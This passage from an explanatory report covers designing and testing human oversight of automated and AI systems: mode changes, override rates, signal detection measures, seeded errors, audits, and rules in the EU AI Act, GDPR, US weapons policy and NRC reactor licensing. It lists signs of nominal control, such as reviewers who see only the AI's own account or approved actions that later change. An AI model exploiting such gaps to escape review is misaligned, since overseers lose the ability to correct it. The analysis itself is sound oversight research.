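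Research that O'Hara and Higgins cite found that operators monitor mode changes poorly and often do not know that one has occurred. Every additional mode gives them another set of duties to remember. Adaptive automation makes modes harder to track because the mode can change without the operator doing anything. A designer can reduce the risk by offering only a few modes, showing the current one where the person is already looking, and stating what the person now has to do, for example "You are approving refunds" instead of "Mode 2".

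A change in allocation may come at a bad time even if the person notices it. The control system in General Electric's reactor returns to manual operation if the reactor shuts down suddenly or another abnormal condition arises. This is reasonable if the automation was designed only for normal conditions, but it gives operators more to do just as their workload rises. A trigger based on workload would instead give more work to the machine. An abnormal event can therefore be a reason for more automation, because people are busy, or for less, because the machine may no longer be reliable. Designers have to decide in advance which reason matters more for each task. For example, software could silence minor alarms after a shutdown, as designers of the NuScale reactor planned, while operators decide how to respond to the fault.

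People may also object when a machine takes control from them. In 2014 Makoto Itoh and Toshiyuki Inagaki tested three ways to stop drivers in a simulator from steering into a passing car. The system sounded an alert, made the steering wheel stiffer, or overrode the driver and steered to a safe position. Overriding was the most effective, but drivers liked it less than the other two. Inagaki and Sheridan had suggested in 2012 that people may accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but be reluctant to accept one that stops them from doing what they want.

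Drivers' preferences alone should not decide the matter, since a driver who has not seen the other car cannot judge well. If the machine has better information and there is no time for discussion, the designer can let the machine override the person for that one action. In most other cases the person should be able to refuse a switch or reverse it, and the reversal should last. If the shop's employee takes refunds back from the agent because something looks wrong, the software should not hand them back to the agent a minute later because the employee seems busy.

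For the shop, a cautious design would let the employee choose when to hand over refunds, and let the software refer single cases at any time. The software could also switch all refunds to approval by itself if requests suddenly tripled, since a mistaken switch would at worst cause a queue in the short term. Only the employee could switch them back.

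## Testing whether human control works

The shop can show an inspector that an employee approves every deletion and watches the refunds. This proves that a person is involved, but not that customers are any safer. The EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that just including a person is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful results.

### Judging control by the harm it prevents

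In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They consider it effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

This is a stricter test than counting errors. Suppose the shop's agent makes ten mistakes in a month: nine wrong refunds of £20 and one wrong deletion that costs £5,000. An employee who stops the nine refunds but misses the deletion has caught 90% of the mistakes but prevented about 3% of the loss. The shop should also subtract any harm the employee causes, for instance by refusing refunds customers were owed.

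Gaube and colleagues describe three aims, each more demanding than the one before. The first is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The second is error detection, where the person must notice a wrong output while the AI is running normally and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, where the person relies on the AI when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, ideally so that they do better together than either does alone. A driver who responds to every alert may pass a test of handover but still fail a test of error detection.

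Oversight also works in layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time. At the systemic layer, a developer monitors results across many patients and retrains a model that is getting worse. At the compliance layer, an officer checks that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties, and can require changes. Each layer needs its own test, because a radiologist who catches every bad report may never notice that the AI performs worse on one group of patients.

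### Four conditions for the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list four things a person needs to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. A person whose only control is a disconnected stop button lacks it. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. A person lacks it if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the person must want to prevent harm.

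Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If so, an employee who lacks one of them can neither control the system effectively nor fairly be blamed for what it does. Elish called this position the moral crumple zone.

The conditions are useful for identifying arrangements that cannot work. They are less useful for telling a good arrangement from a mediocre one, because it is hard to say how much the person needs to know without seeing how many errors they catch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has validated the conditions as a universal test.

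### What to measure

The measurements a designer needs include the share of the AI's errors that people catch, c, and the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, f. Together with the AI's error rate, c and f determine whether review removes more errors than it adds. The designer also needs to measure how long people take to intervene, judged by the slowest cases and not by the average.

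The fourth is how well the person and the machine do together, compared with how well each does alone on the same cases. Leaving out the machine's results on its own is a common way to make human control look better than it is.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons using 10 datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

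Berger and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. But when the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. A designer who mainly wants to catch the AI's errors might therefore reasonably choose to give people the AI's advice, despite the lower overall accuracy.

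The amount of human work also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer may catch few errors because wrong outputs look much like right ones, or because the reviewer is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these factors into sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones) and bias (how much evidence the person wants before objecting). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a reviewer has become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or merely more suspicious.

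Using the same c and f, the formulas are

sensitivity = z(c) − z(f)

bias = −½ × [z(c) + z(f)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who objects at random has equal c and f, so their sensitivity is zero. A positive bias means the person is reluctant to object.

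Here are three imaginary clerks who review the same invoices:

| Clerk | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs overturned (f) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

For clerk A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. The sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and the bias is (1.28 − 0.25) / 2, or about 0.5.

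Clerk B catches more errors than clerk A but is no better at recognising them, and simply objects more often. A manager could probably turn A into B by telling A to be stricter, which would be worthwhile if a missed error cost far more than a wrong reversal. Turning A into C would take better evidence on the screen, better training or more time. (The formulas assume that right and wrong outputs produce bell curves of equal width, and they break down if a clerk catches all the errors or none, which often happens in small tests.)

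In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Those who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their bias shifted just as much. The experiment shows that people's standards can shift without a significant change in accuracy. It does not show that recommendations make reviewers more lenient, because it measured how readily people decided that a theme was present, not how readily they objected to the AI.

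### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations rely on the override rate, the share of outputs that people change or reject, because software can log it automatically. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and a clerk catches 80% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions. The clerk overrides about 50 decisions. A year later the number has fallen to about 18, and there are at least two possible reasons:

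| What changed | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Overrides | AI errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | 10 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| The clerk stopped looking closely | 50 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 40 |

The override rate is the same in both rows, although the second leaves 20 times as many AI errors uncorrected. A high override rate doesn't prove that human control works either, because the clerk may be overturning good decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing individual cases as well as correction rates. Baum and Laux observe that someone who watches carefully and lets a good output pass is still doing the job.

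Override rates are still worth collecting because a sudden change gives the organisation a reason to check whether the AI, the cases or the reviewers have changed.

### Desk analysis and simulator trials

The easiest test is to study the design on paper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends picking one approval step and following a proposed action through it until the effects are permanent. The tester checks whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a refusal blocks every route to the action, and whether an action that changes after approval must be approved again. The writer's own approval queue failed this test.

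Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Desk analysis works well for finding such gaps, but it cannot show how often a tired person will miss an error.

Designers can use a simulator to stage failures that would be too dangerous in real work, and measure how many people notice and how long they take. The first unexpected failure is the most informative, because after it participants know what to look for. Asking participants how well they did is not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

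People may also perform better in a simulator than at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, they missed only 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

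False alarms were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues think more cancers were missed in the clinic mainly because cancer was rare there, about 1% of cases even with the additions, which made radiologists less ready to report it. The two settings also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Sensitivity, calculated with the formulas above, was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8. A designer who had tested these radiologists only in the laboratory would have expected far fewer missed cancers than there were in the clinic.

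### Seeded errors in real work

Evans and colleagues used seeding, which means planting cases with known answers in real work. Seeded errors measure c, and seeded correct outputs, such as the 50 cancer-free mammograms, measure f.

The number of seeded errors determines how much a good result proves, just as the number of clean cases did for Nolla. Catching all of 29 seeded errors shows with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 90%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at least 99% requires catching all of 299.

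| Catch rate to show, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed if all are caught | Seeded errors needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to fix the number of errors in advance, because the confidence figure no longer holds if they keep adding errors until the result looks good. Even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors on average has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29, so failing the test does not prove that the reviewer's rate is below 90%.

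At one seeded error per 100 invoices, an office that handles 100 invoices a day would need 29 working days for the smaller test and more than a year for the larger one, by which time the AI would probably have changed. Most offices can realistically show a catch rate of 90% but not 99%, so they should not design a system whose safety depends on the higher figure.

The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 luggage X-rays with fake weapons added. The images came from an airport where staff caught 88% of such weapons. The screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The 88% therefore probably overstates how many real weapons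 staff would catch. The score is more trustworthy for comparing screeners, since those with high scores also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

Missing information may be especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. People may have different weaknesses, but a test for the invoice clerk should include a missing credit note as well as a wrong total.

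Where software filters the cases first, testers should insert errors before the filter runs, because the person never sees the errors it misses. For example, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Even if reviewers caught every error in those 50, that would reveal little about what happens to the rest.

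### How seeding affects the people tested

Seeding makes errors more common, which can make people more alert. Airports do it partly for this reason, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the seeding continues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven ways to improve searches for rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In signal detection terms, people had become more willing to report a target but not necessarily better at detecting one.

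Seeing a system make errors can also correct excessive trust in it. *Check the box!* cites research in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training checked it more carefully afterwards. But staff may mistake seeded errors for the AI's own and come to distrust a reliable system. Telling them after each seeded error that it was a test avoids this and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

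A seeded error must not cause harm if the reviewer misses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends inserting wrong but harmless proposals and intercepting them after the reviewer decides. Evans and colleagues used invented names and blocked the test cases from producing official reports. An ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists gave written consent without knowing which cases were tests. Even harmless tests take time away from real patients or customers, and a fake emergency could distract a supervisor from a real one.

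Staff should know that seeding takes place and how managers will use the results. Under EU rules, airport screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. This is reasonable only with enough data, because a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will miss at least one of ten errors about 65% of the time. A single miss is therefore almost no evidence of how well that person works. If many people miss the same error, the manager should look at the screen before blaming the staff.

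### Audits of past decisions

Audits use real errors, so they avoid the problem of unrealistic tests. They should cover decisions where the person agreed with the AI, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises, because those decisions include the errors people missed.

Suppose a clerk corrected errors in 30 of 1,000 invoices and accepted the other 970. An auditor rechecks 200 of the accepted invoices and finds errors in 2, which suggests that about 10 of the 970 contain errors. The clerk would then have caught 30 of 40 faulty invoices, or 75%. But with only 2 faulty invoices in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be below 50% or above 90%, so an audit needs a large sample when errors are rare.

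Hindsight can also bias an audit. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rechecking an old image knows that doctors later found cancer. An auditor should therefore judge each case before learning what the reviewer decided or what happened next. Counting complaints is a poor substitute for an audit because customers may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences.

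### Rare failures and disputed answers

If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, someone who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. Observing 29 real failures would take about 290,000 cases. Seeding the cases with deliberate failures supplies enough to measure, but frequent failures may make people more watchful than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on how well they would normally do.

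Some cases have no agreed right answer. Two competent managers may choose different candidates for a job, and definitions of fairness can conflict. Testers can still use cases on which independent experts agree, or give reviewers two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the decisions differ. Some unfairness is visible only across many decisions, as when an AI rejects far more women than equally qualified men. An organisation could test the systemic layer by giving its analysts a month of invented decisions that contains this kind of pattern and seeing whether they notice it.

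### Compliance tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking that an organisation meets a legal duty of oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias. Or researchers can run an experiment to test whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. The checklist requires few resources, but an organisation can pass it even if its overseers miss almost every bad output. The experiment measures how well overseers perform, but it requires expertise, its results may not apply to another workplace, and it may need repeating whenever the AI or the staff change.

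Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. That may be too lenient, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to use a checklist alone only to reject an arrangement, never to approve one that guards against serious harm. Many small offices could run a test with 29 seeded errors. Such a test also makes it harder for an organisation to argue afterwards that whatever it did was the best possible oversight, which Langer and colleagues warn can happen when standards are vague.

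### Signs that control is nominal

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies a system by how people behave, so one whose reviewers approve by reflex does not count as having human approval, whatever its settings. Few of the following signs are conclusive alone, but each is a reason to run a proper test:

- People approve cases faster than anyone could read them.
- The reviewer sees only the AI's own account of what it did.
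- A refused action can still go ahead by another route, or an approved one can change without returning for approval.
- Nobody has tried the stop button under realistic conditions.
- Reviewers have to justify a refusal but not an approval, or have a target for the number of cases they complete.
- The override rate stays the same after the AI changes or after testers add known errors.
- Two people are responsible for the same check, and each assumes that the other does it.
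- Refusals pile up for the same reason, and nobody changes the system.
- The person who would take the blame has no power to pause the machine.
- Nobody can say, even roughly, what share of errors the reviewers catch.

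## Meeting legal and regulatory requirements

Some rules require a particular human role or record however well the arrangement performs, so a shop can get good results when it tests its employee with deliberately planted errors and still break the law. Other rules let the designer choose between human approval and human supervision. Both kinds appear in the European Union's laws on AI and personal data, in US policy on autonomous weapons and in the licensing of US reactors.

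### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI that protects people's safety in certain regulated products. The Act's list probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund agent, but it would cover a tool that ranks job applicants.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives invented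 examples for a hiring tool.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean in hiring |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the developers never tested the tool on applications from drivers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter's training includes rankings that are plainly wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 is a position among the applicants, not an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
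| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can interview someone the tool ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The recruiter can halt the ranking without losing any applications |

The law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of automation bias does little to reduce it. In the experiments described earlier, the measures that reduced it changed the person's task or incentives, for instance by asking for a judgement before showing the machine's answer. A warning in a manual changes neither the task nor the incentives, and the provider does not control how many applications the recruiter must handle in an hour.

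Article 26 therefore also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority may be the hardest of these to secure. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, says that some companies have let senior staff go and then hired them back as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. A contractor may have little standing to overrule a system that the company chose.

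For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether a person must approve each decision or supervise the system and intervene when needed. A recruiter who must confirm every rejection is in the loop, and one who can reverse automatic rejections is on the loop. Either arrangement could satisfy Article 14 if the oversight is effective, though data protection law may rule out the on-the-loop arrangement.

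### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires approval for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each verifier confirms 10% of false matches and 90% of true ones, two working independently would both confirm only 1% of false matches and 81% of true ones. To keep them independent, the screen should hide the first verifier's answer from the second.

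According to the Act's explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. More importantly, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match there can lead to an arrest.

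### The postponed dates

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were both late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

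A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may not last long, because a company that replaces the model behind its hiring tool in 2028 may have changed the design significantly. The company would need dated records of each version to argue otherwise.

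### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. Wrongly refusing someone a £20 refund would rarely have a significant enough effect.

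An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so a designer should check the current text.

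In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms and argued that its customers, such as the lender, made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

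A company that sells scores therefore cannot assume that having a human at the customer's office takes its product outside Article 22, because that depends on how far the customer relies on the score. A loan officer who has to confirm 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds, is in the loop, since no refusal takes effect without the officer's click. But the bank would struggle to show that the officer decides anything.

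### One reading of the two articles

Baum and Laux read Article 22 as calling for human approval and Article 14 as calling for human supervision. As worded, Article 22 turns on whether a person took part in the decision, so someone who clicks "approve" without thinking might satisfy it. Article 14 requires the person to oversee the system effectively. Baum and Laux conclude that good supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the approval that Article 22 seems to require.

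The distinction between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control is useful, but the law does not follow it neatly. European data protection authorities have long advised that token human involvement does not count under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied much the same standard to Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber did not persuade the court that its human reviewers had played more than a symbolic part. In some cases, Article 22 also allows human intervention to come after an automated decision, which is closer to on-the-loop supervision than to in-the-loop approval.

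Article 14 also covers people in the loop. Its clause on automation bias refers particularly to systems that give people recommendations for their own decisions, and its two-person check is an approval step. Baum and Laux can reply that the same person may both decide and oversee, but a designer who took their reading as a rule might wrongly conclude that Article 14 does not apply to approval steps.

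A cautious bank would meet both standards for loans by having an officer with independent evidence decide each refusal and having someone else review the pattern of refusals every month.

### Human judgement over weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

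A commander might therefore exercise the required judgement before launch, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, without anyone having to approve each shot. According to the article in War on the Rocks, the word "loop" wrongly suggests continuous human oversight, which even many conventional weapons lack. For example, a gun crew cannot call back a shell it has fired.

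The directive's definitions still depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Many weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised defences against attacks too sudden for people to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" lets the rule cover both a missile battery and a slow surveillance drone, but gives designers no threshold to test against.

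A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A supplier should therefore check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for both faster adoption of AI and systems that respect the chain of command. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what would reduce the risk if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

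A Senate committee has tried to make the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", harder to remove. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Military doctrine may change the human role even if that phrase remains. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes guidance from April 2026 on an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control, and the same directive could permit both. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

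Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Agreement requires consensus, so a single country can block it. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the expert group's mandate led up to a review conference in November 2026. A draft the group discussed in 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

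### Function allocation in a reactor licence

Nuclear regulators examine how work is divided between people and machines. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) contains the criteria that NRC staff use to review an applicant's functions and how they are allocated. It is guidance, not law. The binding rules for conventional applications require, among other things, a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles, and following NUREG-0711 is a well-established way to show this.

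An applicant can submit a plan of its method first and the results later, or submit the finished results at the start. The results must include the safety functions, the final allocation, the method behind it and the technical basis for every allocation. The NRC accepts successful operating experience as part of that basis if the applicant documents it.

NUREG-0711 also requires the applicant to describe the whole job that the separate allocations leave for people, and to check that their duties do not interfere with each other. This guards against the leftover problem. The guidance recognises several degrees of automation, including operation by consent, where the machine takes control of a function when people direct it to, and operation by exception, where it runs the function alone except in predefined situations that need a person. Operation by exception is not quite supervision as defined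 here, because a supervisor may also have to intervene in situations that nobody predefined.

### Reactors that need no operator action

In 2026 the NRC added another route to a licence, Part 53 of its regulations, which took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Part 53 is optional, and the older routes remain open. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than those routes, but it is more explicit about function allocation because it makes the analysis a legal requirement.

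The rule (the eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*) requires applicants to assign safety functions to human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent characteristics, or to a combination of these. These categories cover natural circulation, which had no obvious place in Price's matrix. Applicants must also describe the roles of people and automation in normal operation, emergencies and maintenance, and obtain the NRC's approval for a staffing plan.

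Part 53 distinguishes plants that depend on people to deal with accidents from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, which do not. To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must meet five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. In plain terms:

- It meets the safety limits without counting on any human action to control an accident.
- A systematic analysis of risk confirms this.
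- The function allocation shows that no safety function relies on such an action.
- No credible human error can disable the safety features, and no credible equipment failure makes manual operation necessary.
- The backup layers of protection do not need important human actions either.

A conventional reactor whose operators must seal off a leaking steam generator would fail the first criterion. A plant cooled by natural circulation might need no operator during an accident, but it would still fail the fourth criterion if a maintenance worker could block the flow by leaving a valve closed.

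Even in a self-reliant plant, operators must monitor the reactor continually and be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they work, but the plant's safety case cannot depend on their doing so. This is a good model for other supervised machines, because the supervisor can prevent unforeseen harm but the designers may not use supervision to excuse a hazard they knew about. The operators work under a general licence, which Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) presents as one of the rule's main changes.

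An applicant should decide early which kind of plant it is designing. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) explain that this classification largely determines how much human factors work the NRC expects. They also warn that a highly autonomous plant whose operators may have to step in during unexpected events poses very different human factors challenges from one whose operators can only shut it down.

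### Whether laws should rely on human oversight

Ben Green argued in 2022 that many laws on human oversight do harm. Green examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that human oversight policies ask people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest they mostly cannot do. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the official overseeing it appears to be a safeguard. When something goes wrong, that official may end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

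Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Defenders of oversight accept much of this criticism. Baum and Laux agree that rubber-stamping is not oversight, but think overseers can provide it if they are prepared and have a real ability to intervene. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, calls oversight important but unreliable, and attributes the unreliability to a narrow focus on one person and one machine. Professionals maintain their judgement partly by consulting colleagues, and Banks fears that an AI's confident answers will make them do so less. On this view, an organisation could improve oversight by giving overseers time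 to discuss doubtful cases and direct contact with the developers. The argument comes from sociology, and it would be worth testing whether such overseers catch more errors.

The defenders are right that oversight can work. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI did at least as well as the usual two readers. But that was a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, which is the sort of proof Green wants. The disagreement is about what to do before such evidence exists. For decisions that can take away someone's liberty or income, Green seems right to require evidence first, since the people affected would otherwise be the ones harmed if oversight turned out not to work. For small, reversible decisions, a public review could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

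Green's standard also requires more than good testing. Doctronic's pilot in Utah had a careful plan for human review, but the state signed the agreement without the outside scrutiny that Green proposes.

### Records to keep

The same few records help to answer most of these rules, and a designer can create them most cheaply while making the decisions.

| Record | What it should contain | Where it helps |
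|---|---|---|
| Applicable rules | Each rule, the version, and the date someone last checked it | Postponed AI Act duties; revised weapons policy |
| Function allocation | Who or what performs each function, why, and the options rejected | Reactor licences |
| Human role for each action | Approval or supervision, and what happens if nobody is there | Articles 14 and 22; reactor licences |
| Overseers | Their training, authority, workload and power to stop the system | Article 26; reactor staffing plans |
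| Tests | Errors caught, correct outputs overturned, response times and test conditions | Article 14; weapons policy; Green's proposal |
| Decisions | What the person saw, what they decided and when | Article 22; the two-person biometric check |
| Changes | Dated versions of the model, the screen and the division of work | The AI Act's exemption for older systems |

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, and deployers must generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short when someone disputes a decision on a loan or job application. But the logs often contain personal data, so the GDPR prevents an organisation from keeping them indefinitely without a reason.

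Courts and regulators can also use an organisation's records of decisions as evidence against it. If a bank's log shows that a loan officer confirmed 300 refusals in four seconds each, that is good evidence that the decisions were automated. The bank should look for this pattern and correct the practice before a court or regulator asks for the log.
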